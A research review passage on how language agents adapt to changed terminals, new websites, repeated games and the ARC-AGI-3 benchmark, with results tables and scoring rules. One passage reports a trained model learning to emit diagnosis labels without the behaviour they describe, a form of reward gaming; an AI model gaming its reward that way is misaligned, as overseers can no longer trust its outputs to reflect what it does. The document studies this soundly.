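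Telling agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to make repairs, raised the average to 59%. With this message alone, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their undetected mistakes. When the message also named the failing test, they fixed between a quarter and a half. As with AGNI's notes, the newer models could often correct a problem once it was pointed out. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test, by 3 to 9 points.

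### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could improve adaptation. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on tasks from Endless Terminals and tested it on other tasks from the same collection. Their main method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that runs each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. ECHO adds a second objective, predicting the terminal's output, so the agent also learns something like a world model.

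The study compared three training sets of equal size. The first contained 8,000 original tasks. In the second, changed versions replaced half of the tasks, so the model saw each task in only one form. The third contained 4,000 tasks in both their original and changed forms.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Changed score as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
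| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap between success on original and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points. But success on changed tasks remained about a fifth of success on original ones, so the wider gap reflects better performance on the original tasks, not a weaker ability to adapt. The gap also widened with ECHO, although success on changed tasks almost quadrupled.

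Training on changed environments had a much clearer benefit. A model trained on each task in both its original and changed forms succeeded on 29.5% of new changed tasks, compared with 11.1% for ordinary GRPO, with no loss on original tasks. ECHO came close to this without training on any changed environments, which suggests that learning to predict the terminal's responses also helps. The experiments with changed environments used only GRPO, so it is unknown whether combining them with ECHO would improve results further.

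The improvement carried over only weakly to another collection, TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%. The larger Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, improving from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals and from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite. AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so these results don't show how well the trained models would handle changes from another source.

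In the last row of the table, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying before running it. This raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%. Singh and colleagues then tried to reward the labelled behaviour directly, with little success. One scheme rewarded the model for attempting a new fix after a diagnosis or revision label. The model then used those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its share of failed commands rose from 17.0% to 41.2% and its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. It had learned to produce the labels more reliably than the behaviour they were meant to describe.

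Engländer and colleagues also had trouble training the behaviour they wanted. They fine-tuned a model to imitate three kinds of examples, including runs in which files disappeared and later returned, but none made it more likely to use the solutions it discovered. Singh and colleagues instead rewarded success in environments where the old strategy failed, which may be why only they saw a clear improvement. However, their agents start every attempt afresh, whereas meta-reinforcement learning across episodes trains an agent to use what it learned in earlier attempts.

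## Language agents given ways to learn from new websites and games

The AGNI tests added one undisclosed change to tasks that agents could already solve. A new website or game can differ from those an agent trained on in its layout, its commands and the results of actions, all at once. Training in other environments usually helps only a little, and sometimes makes the agent worse. Researchers have therefore tried letting language agents learn in the new environment, by exploring a site before the first task or by playing the same game many times. Others add meta-training, which rewards an agent for making good use of its earlier attempts.

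### How well training transfers between environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small language models by reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time, then tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA asks questions that require a search engine, TextCraft is about crafting items in Minecraft, ALFWorld simulates household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world. These are the average scores of the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, out of 100:

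| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

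Training in one environment usually helped the model in others, but only slightly. It improved in 15 of the 20 cases where it had trained elsewhere, and its average gain across all 20 was 3.44 points, compared with about 41 points in the environment it trained in. The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the SearchQA-trained model had learned to search for the key details. The SearchQA-trained model still scored 39 points less than the model trained on WebShop.

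Training on BabyAI, by contrast, cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list and could no longer choose valid actions without it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. The smaller model's ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.19 to 4.50.

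*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found much less positive transfer with Llama-3.1-8B. Training in one environment lowered success in another in 16 of 18 comparisons. For example, WebShop training reduced ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8%. This may be partly because the starting models already had some training in several of the test environments, so they had more to forget. But the model that lost 15 points on ALFWorld had previously been trained only on WebShop.

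Adding irrelevant details to the training observations, such as the colour of a wall, reduced the loss of performance in other environments. ALFWorld success after WebShop training was then 17.8%, recovering 7 of the 15 lost points. Across six comparisons, the added details raised combined success in the other environments by 6% to 33%. Liu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning during training helped preserve skills in those environments.

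Further training can teach a model a new environment without erasing what it learned in the old one. Xi and colleagues trained a 7B model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, after which it scored 82.50 on TextCraft and still scored 86.32 on WebShop. But this required a second full training run, which is rarely possible for every site an agent visits.

### Exploring a website before the first task

In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that need neither meta-training nor human demonstrations. One deals with unfamiliar labels. For example, an agent on a new travel site may look for a "Search" button when the button is labelled "Go". The other deals with wrong expectations about what an action does. The agent may expect the button to show flights when it opens a calendar.

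For unfamiliar labels and formats, the agent learns a small vector δ while it works. The vector is added to the model's last hidden layer, H, just before the fixed output matrix W turns that layer into scores for the next word:

scores = (H + δ)Wᵀ

At the start of an episode, δ is zero. Before each action, one gradient step of size η makes the text currently in the context easier to predict:

δ ← δ − η∇L(δ)

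Here L is the error in predicting each word from the words before it. If "Go" appears on the page, the update makes the model more likely to write "Go". The gains were modest. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, the success rate of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 17% to 18%. On three sets of tasks that involve calling software functions, it rose by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

To learn what a site's buttons do, the agent explores the site before it gets any tasks:

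1. A language model invents ten users of the site, such as a first-time visitor who tries to search for a flight without choosing a date.
2. The agent acts out each user's visit for up to 30 steps, with instructions to try new actions.
3. After each action, a model writes down what changed, for example that clicking "Go" opened a calendar.
4. Another model deletes trivial and repeated rules. On WebArena this left between 18 and 53 of the 334 rules per site.

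The agent then receives the remaining rules with every task on that site. They act as a world model written in words, and no weights change. The results for GPT-4.1 varied greatly across WebArena:

| Part of WebArena | Tasks | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
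| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Tasks across several sites | 48 | 2% | 23% |

On tasks across several sites, the number of successes rose from about 1 to 11 out of 48, so 77% still failed. In the other rows, GPT-4.1 failed 55% to 73% of the tasks on a single site even with the rules. Tasks that span two sites are probably harder because they give it more chances to go wrong. The rules describe the effects of single actions, but the agent still has to plan a long sequence and carry information from one site to the next.

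The jump is also large partly because the starting point was unusually low. The weaker GPT-4o mini solved 12% of these tasks both with and without the rules.

GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with rules on GitLab and the two shopping parts. Chen and colleagues suggest that simple sites mostly behave as a language model would expect, so the rules add little information while the longer context hurts performance. They report an overall increase from 30% to 35%, but weighting the rows above by the number of tasks gives about 34% without rules and 35% with them, so the overall benefit for GPT-4.1 may be only about one point. The evidence is better for GPT-4o mini, whose overall success rose from 12% to 18%. It did just as well with rules from its own exploration as with rules from GPT-4.1's, so the benefit did not depend on a stronger model.

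### Playing the same game fifty times

An agent that explores before its first task gets no feedback on how well it will do that task. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, gave agents such feedback by letting them replay a text adventure. Their benchmark, J-TTL, uses six games in which the player types commands and earns points for progress. An agent plays one game for 50 episodes of at most 110 commands each, and the game always restarts from the same state. With R(e) for the points in episode e, its score is

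Σₑ R(e) / (50 · R_max),

where R_max is the highest possible number of points in one episode. A score of 1 would mean perfect play from the first episode. Points lost during learning lower the score, as they would increase regret.

The scores below are averages over the six games. The two methods that update weights used Qwen3-32B, and the others used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | What changes between episodes | Average score |
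|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 0.11 |
| Full history | Earlier transcripts go into the context | 0.13 |
| Retrieval | The agent looks up similar moments from earlier episodes | 0.18 |
| Summary | A model condenses all earlier episodes | 0.25 |
| Reflexion | A model criticizes the last episode and writes a plan | 0.32 |
| EvoPrompt | A model tries out variations of the agent's instructions | 0.34 |
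| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, by imitating actions from past play | 0.23 |
| GRPO | The weights, by reinforcement learning from points | 0.30 |
| EvoTest | Instructions, memory, settings and helper code | 0.47 |

Agents barely improved when they kept their full history, but their score almost tripled when a model wrote a critique explaining what to do differently.

EvoTest uses a separate model, OpenAI's o3, to revise the agent between episodes. After each episode, o3 reads the transcript and rewrites the agent's instructions. It also records which commands earned points and which made no progress, adjusts settings such as the randomness of the agent's choices, and can revise a small program that summarizes progress. From the resulting candidate versions, EvoTest picks the one with the highest average score plus a bonus, which is larger for versions that have played fewer episodes.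 If a new version does badly, the system can return to an older one.

On the game Detective, EvoTest scored 0.94. Its score was 0.52 without new instructions, 0.68 without the bonus, and 0.82 without the memory.

EvoTest averaged 0.47, which closes 40% of the gap between the agent that doesn't learn and perfect play. Most of its lead comes from two games, Detective and Library, where it scored 0.94 and 0.77. On the other four games it averaged 0.28, compared with 0.23 for Reflexion.

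EvoTest's lead over weight updates is also smaller than it appears in the table, where the weight-update methods used a different model. When He and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for every role on three of the games, EvoTest averaged 0.35 and GRPO 0.31, with GRPO slightly ahead on one game, Balances. The benchmark puts weight updates at a disadvantage because a single episode with few rewards provides very little data for reinforcement learning.

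Because the game always starts in the same state, an agent can succeed by remembering a sequence of commands. He et al. acknowledge that what EvoTest learns is brittle and might fail if, for example, a key were in a different room. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly an agent masters one game, and a good score is not evidence that the agent could cope if that game changed.

### Rewarding an agent across several attempts

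The language models in EvoTest had not been specially trained to learn from earlier attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added such training with a method called LaMer. It applies the principle of RL² to a language model, which keeps its experience as text in its context.

During training, the agent has up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting state. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next one. The series ends when the agent succeeds. LaMer maximizes the expected reward over the whole series:

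J(θ) = E[ Σₙ γ_trajⁿ Σₜ γ_stepᵗ rₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ ]

Here n numbers the attempts from 0 to 2, t numbers the steps within an attempt, and rₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward at step t of attempt n. The discount γ_step applies to later steps and γ_traj to later attempts. An action in attempt n gets credit for

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ_{m>n} γ_trajᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾,

where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, and g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the total for a later attempt m. With the standard setting of γ_traj = 0.6, an action in a failed first attempt still earns credit of 0.6 if the agent succeeds on the second, or 0.36 if it succeeds on the third. Reflections also earn credit from the reward in the next attempt.

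Suppose an agent learns nothing from a cautious strategy that succeeds in 50% of attempts, while an exploratory strategy succeeds in 40% of first attempts and 90% of later ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so it favors the cautious strategy. Ignoring the discount within attempts, LaMer's objective over three attempts is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.045 = 0.695 for the cautious strategy and 0.40 + 0.324 + 0.019 = 0.743 for the exploratory one, so LaMer favors exploration.

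Jiang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three tasks: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck; MineSweeper, where the player works out which cells hide mines; and WebShop, the simulated shop described above. They compared LaMer with GiGPO, the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method in their tests, training both on the same number of attempts.

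| Task | Method | Success within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

After three attempts, LaMer was ahead of GiGPO by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two gains.) LaMer was behind after one attempt on MineSweeper and WebShop, as expected of an agent that explores first. The difference is clearest after a failure. In MineSweeper, when the first attempt failed, the second succeeded 40% of the time for LaMer and 6% for GiGPO.

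A second attempt can succeed because the agent learned from the first, or because it tried something different. If LaMer's attempts on MineSweeper were independent and each had a 44.1% chance of success, it would succeed within three attempts 83% of the time, which is more than it achieved. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts were more varied than the ordinary agent's, so variety may explain part of its advantage.

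However, LaMer's success does depend on what the agent remembers. On Sokoban, a version that kept only a record of its actions succeeded within three attempts 34.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for one that kept only its reflections. Keeping only reflections also worked slightly better than keeping both on all three tasks, perhaps because reflections are shorter and more focused. Erasing the memory between attempts would test more directly how much LaMer learns from it.

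Unlike the agents that Mandi and colleagues fine-tuned, LaMer has only three attempts and fixed weights, so it can't make up for poor exploration with long practice.

### Harder puzzles and unseen chores

LaMer kept its advantage on puzzles harder than those in training. Both agents did worse as Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper, but at the highest difficulty LaMer was still ahead by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper.

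They also trained agents on four kinds of ALFWorld chore and tested them on two others: cooling an object before putting it away, and putting away two objects.

| Method | Average on the four training chores | Cooling an object | Putting away two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 59.5% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 94.4% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

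LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 23 and 14 points on the unseen chores, but also by 11 points on the familiar ones, so part of its advantage comes from being better at household tasks in general. Its average success still fell by 29 points between familiar and unseen chores, compared with 36 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The unseen chores also resemble the familiar ones, since the training set included heating an object and putting it away. Testing new goals in a familiar household involves a much smaller change than moving from BabyAI to WebShop.

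### Opponents with different strategies

In a competitive game, a strategy that beats one opponent may lose to another. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to work out how an opponent plays. The agent plays a series of three games against the same opponent, without knowing which opponent it is, and writes a reflection after each game. It may face a different opponent in the next series.

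MAGE rewards improvement from one game to the next. If the results of three games are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂. These add up to R₃, so without discounting only the final result counts, and the agent can use the earlier games to look for its opponent's weaknesses. During training, MAGE compares each result only with results against the same opponent. Otherwise, poor moves against a weak player could score higher than good moves against a strong one. Mixing opponents in this comparison reduced the success rate at tic-tac-toe from 67.2% to 54.7%.

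MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of tic-tac-toe series against a game-playing program called MCTS-100, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. MAGE was not trained against MCTS-1000, a stronger program that is almost impossible to beat, but its rate of draws against that program rose from 81.2% to 100%. An agent trained against a single opponent did slightly better against MCTS-100 but took longer to reach 100% draws against MCTS-1000.

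Results in Kuhn poker, a simple three-card game, showed no sign of a benefit. MAGE and GiGPO both scored 65.6%, which Yang and colleagues describe as the theoretical maximum. An untrained agent already scored 64.8%, so training could add almost nothing.

MAGE also reached 100% on WebShop, up from 66.4% on the first attempt. But the measure counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so five independent attempts, each with a 66.4% chance of success, would solve 99.6% of tasks without any learning. LaMer scored 70.3% in this comparison, compared with the 89.1% that Jiang and colleagues reported. MAGE's experiments used the model's built-in reasoning mode and LaMer's original ones did not, so the ranking of the two methods may depend on such settings. None of these tests includes an opponent that changes its strategy within a series.

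### The cost of updating context, memory and weights

Adapting in context needs no training but, as Mirtaheri and colleagues point out, it adds to the computation needed for later tasks. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), agents with adapted weights needed 62.6% fewer input tokens for writing tasks than agents that adapted in context, and 88.3% fewer for data visualization. The agents that adapted in context also wrote longer responses.

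| Method | Cost of learning | Cost in later tasks or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a website and writing rules | About 7 million tokens per site, once | The rules take up space in every prompt |
| Learning a vector for unfamiliar formats | About 3% more delay for each update | The agent starts again in each episode |
| EvoTest | 20–30 seconds per episode, using a strong second model | The agent reads its instructions and consults its memory |
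| GRPO on J-TTL | 5–10 minutes per episode on four H100 processors | No extra text in the prompt |
| LaMer | About twice the training time of ordinary reinforcement learning, before deployment | The agent writes and reads reflections |

Whether a method is worth its initial compute depends on how long the agent will use what it learns. On WebArena's Reddit site, 7 million tokens of exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 13 percentage points over 106 tasks. That is about 14 extra successes at around half a million tokens each, and the tokens per extra success would fall if the agent had more tasks on the site. On the shopping site, the same amount of exploration lowered the success rate. For weight updates, if training takes as much compute as processing 10 million tokens and removes 20,000 tokens of notes from each task, the savings match the training compute after 500 tasks.

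*Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation* (ICLR 2026) compares updates to context, external memory and weights by their accuracy and the time they take. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The J-TTL results illustrate the idea. Reflexion took 15 to 25 seconds per update and scored 0.32, while GRPO took 5 to 10 minutes and scored 0.30, so GRPO is not on the frontier. EvoTest is on it because the faster methods all scored lower. These times exclude time spent playing the games, and GRPO used a different model, so the frontier could look different in another setting.

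The ICLR study also found that adaptation helps most when an agent needs to use its existing knowledge and skills better. The gains were limited when tasks required new facts. In the website experiments, the rules that helped agents were often new facts about a site, and a difference in feedback may explain why. The agents in the ICLR study learned from signals such as whether an answer was correct or a software test passed, which may not reveal the missing fact. On a website, an agent can observe the fact directly, for example by clicking "Go" and seeing a calendar.

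## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly an agent learns a game it has never seen, without instructions. Every action the agent takes to work out the rules counts against its score, whereas EvoTest's agents could replay one text adventure 50 times and memorize the right commands. In March 2026, the leading language models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. Better models account for much of this rise, but the same model can score very differently depending on whether it keeps its earlier reasoning.

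### Puzzle games with no stated rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the researcher François Chollet, built 135 games for the benchmark (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it presses one of up to five keys or clicks on a cell, and some games let it undo its last move. Nobody tells it what these actions do or how to win. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help.

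Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing video games. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some objects pursue goals.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder and use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones.

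About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize therefore calls the games 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person can't finish all of them. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

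### A squared penalty for extra actions

The score for a level compares the number of actions the agent takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* currently defines the baseline as the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. If the number of players is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower the agent's score.

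The squaring is meant to penalize blind search. ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level, at which point completing the level would score only 4%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so an agent that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. (The formula in the paper squares this cap, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the scoring rules both give 115%.) An agent can now score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level. For example, an agent that scores 115% on the first four of five levels can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100% on the game.

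A perfect score also doesn't mean zero regret, because the human players who set the baseline had to explore too. Suppose a level can be finished in 6 actions, the human baseline is 10, and the agent takes 8. The agent gets the highest possible score, although it used two more actions than an agent that already knew the rules would need.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The first row below comes from the benchmark's paper and the others from ARC Prize's *Results*.

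| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models at launch | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

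These scores come from different test conditions. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% with a harness that preserved its reasoning, but only 62.7% with the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special setup. ARC Prize also changed the standard test when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, by rewriting the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. Because of the cost, it did not retest the six earlier models, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

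Even so, the models clearly improved. With the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months.

A model can do well on static puzzles but poorly on the games. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark from the same foundation, a model sees worked examples of a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new case. Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In the games, an agent has to produce its own examples by acting and work out what counts as winning.

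### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

Language models of this kind reason privately before they reply. The standard harness keeps each reply in the conversation, including any notes the model wrote, but discards the private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to this loss of reasoning, which forced the model to work out the game again before every move.

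It was also losing its record of the game, because the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 pictures fitted, too few to cover a late level, which can take 50 actions.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. *Compaction* summarizes a conversation that has grown too long, instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

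The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the model's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. The latter two scores come from the harder semi-private games, so the comparison overstates the gain from the settings, which was 25 points rather than 30. It also does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5.

Chollet accepted the settings in principle. He distinguished general settings that every customer can use from harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, which remained prohibited. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

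ARC Prize then ran its own comparison on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
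| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Better memory raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 points at high effort. It also made the agent cheaper to run at every effort level.

This is strong evidence about memory, because the model, its weights and the games were the same in both columns. Like the agents that learn from their own history, Astra had to keep everything it learned in its context. With the standard harness, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move, but effort made almost no difference when its reasoning was preserved, probably because it could work out a rule once and reuse it.

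However, the comparison changed two settings at once, so it does not show which kind of memory mattered most. In the first row, the score rose by 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of that gain came from compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation. ARC Prize also cannot see the preserved reasoning, so outsiders can't check what it contains.

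Memory alone was not enough either. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, far below Astra's score on the harder ones.

Which harness is fairer depends on what the score is meant to measure. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that erases the model's recent reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no human player had. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same simple interface and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. Scores from the standard harness partly measure how well a model can write down what it has learned. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

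### Astra's notes and programs

Astra developed a compact notation for each game in the notes it carried forward. One note in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of mechanisms that Astra identified by colour number. Other notes recorded where each control was, or the player's position and direction on a given turn. Together, the notes formed a symbolic world model consisting of a list of objects, the rules for how they interact, and the steps still to take.

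ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a route-finding program. It added programs for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. JEPA-TTT similarly used prediction error to update its world model, but correcting a program can be much faster. In a game without randomness, one wrong prediction disproves an explicit rule, whereas a neural network usually needs many small updates.

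Astra's notes show how it represented the games, but not how much the notation helped. Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and scored only 30.2%. Astra wrote notes in the standard harness too, but scored much lower there than it did with preserved reasoning, so the notes did not contain everything it needed.

With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

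The comparison counts only actions in the game. Human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for finishing, regardless of how many actions they took, so they had little reason to think hard before each key press. Astra could reason at length, at a cost of roughly $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Training aimed at this kind of game

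The test games are private, so a company can't train a model on their solutions, but it could still train on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this probably happened with the two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. While solving one of their puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although it hadn't been given the code.

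The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored about 10 points higher than Anthropic's Fable-class models. On Witness, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

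Individual Witness games showed the same pattern. In one with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have relied on prior knowledge. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, and it is a good reason to doubt that Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 would carry over to other kinds of puzzle. But Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on, and ARC Prize credits the gain to better logical reasoning. These results also predate the models that scored close to 100%.

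If companies did train on similar games, the models would still have to adapt, as AdA did in new XLand tasks. The scores would show fast learning within a familiar family of games, which is a narrower ability than learning any new game. Systems built for this family can score high. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and all the winning systems can run offline.

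### Public games and hand-built harnesses

Scores on the public games are weaker evidence because developers can study those games. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human solutions, and it leaves public scores off its official leaderboard. This objection applies less to OpenAI's experiment than to a single high score, because the experiment compared the same model on the same games with general settings.

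A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

Neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* names as the harness's targets, so this example does not fit well with the account in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which presents it as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. Difficulty may also explain part of the contrast, since half of the human players finished tr87 but only one in seven finished bp35. The result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and use the controls, so its failures without the harness had another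 cause. It also shows that a strategy supplied by people can help enormously in one game and not at all in another.

The settings that helped Astra, by contrast, contain no advice about games, and they brought its score close to 100% on games that neither OpenAI nor the public had seen.

### Short games with fixed rules

The near-perfect scores on the semi-private games show that a language model with fixed weights can discover controls, rules and goals from a few actions, at least as efficiently as most people. Its only reward is progress to the next level. These games have no pre-shift score, so the recovered share can't be calculated, but the model nearly matches the human baseline.

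The games also remove many of the difficulties that other agents face. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an agent can learn from one observation what a robot on slippery ground would need many steps to learn. A player can restart a level and in some games undo a move, so a mistake wastes a few actions instead of causing a fall, as it might for a robot. Games are short too, with a median of 7.4 minutes per human attempt.

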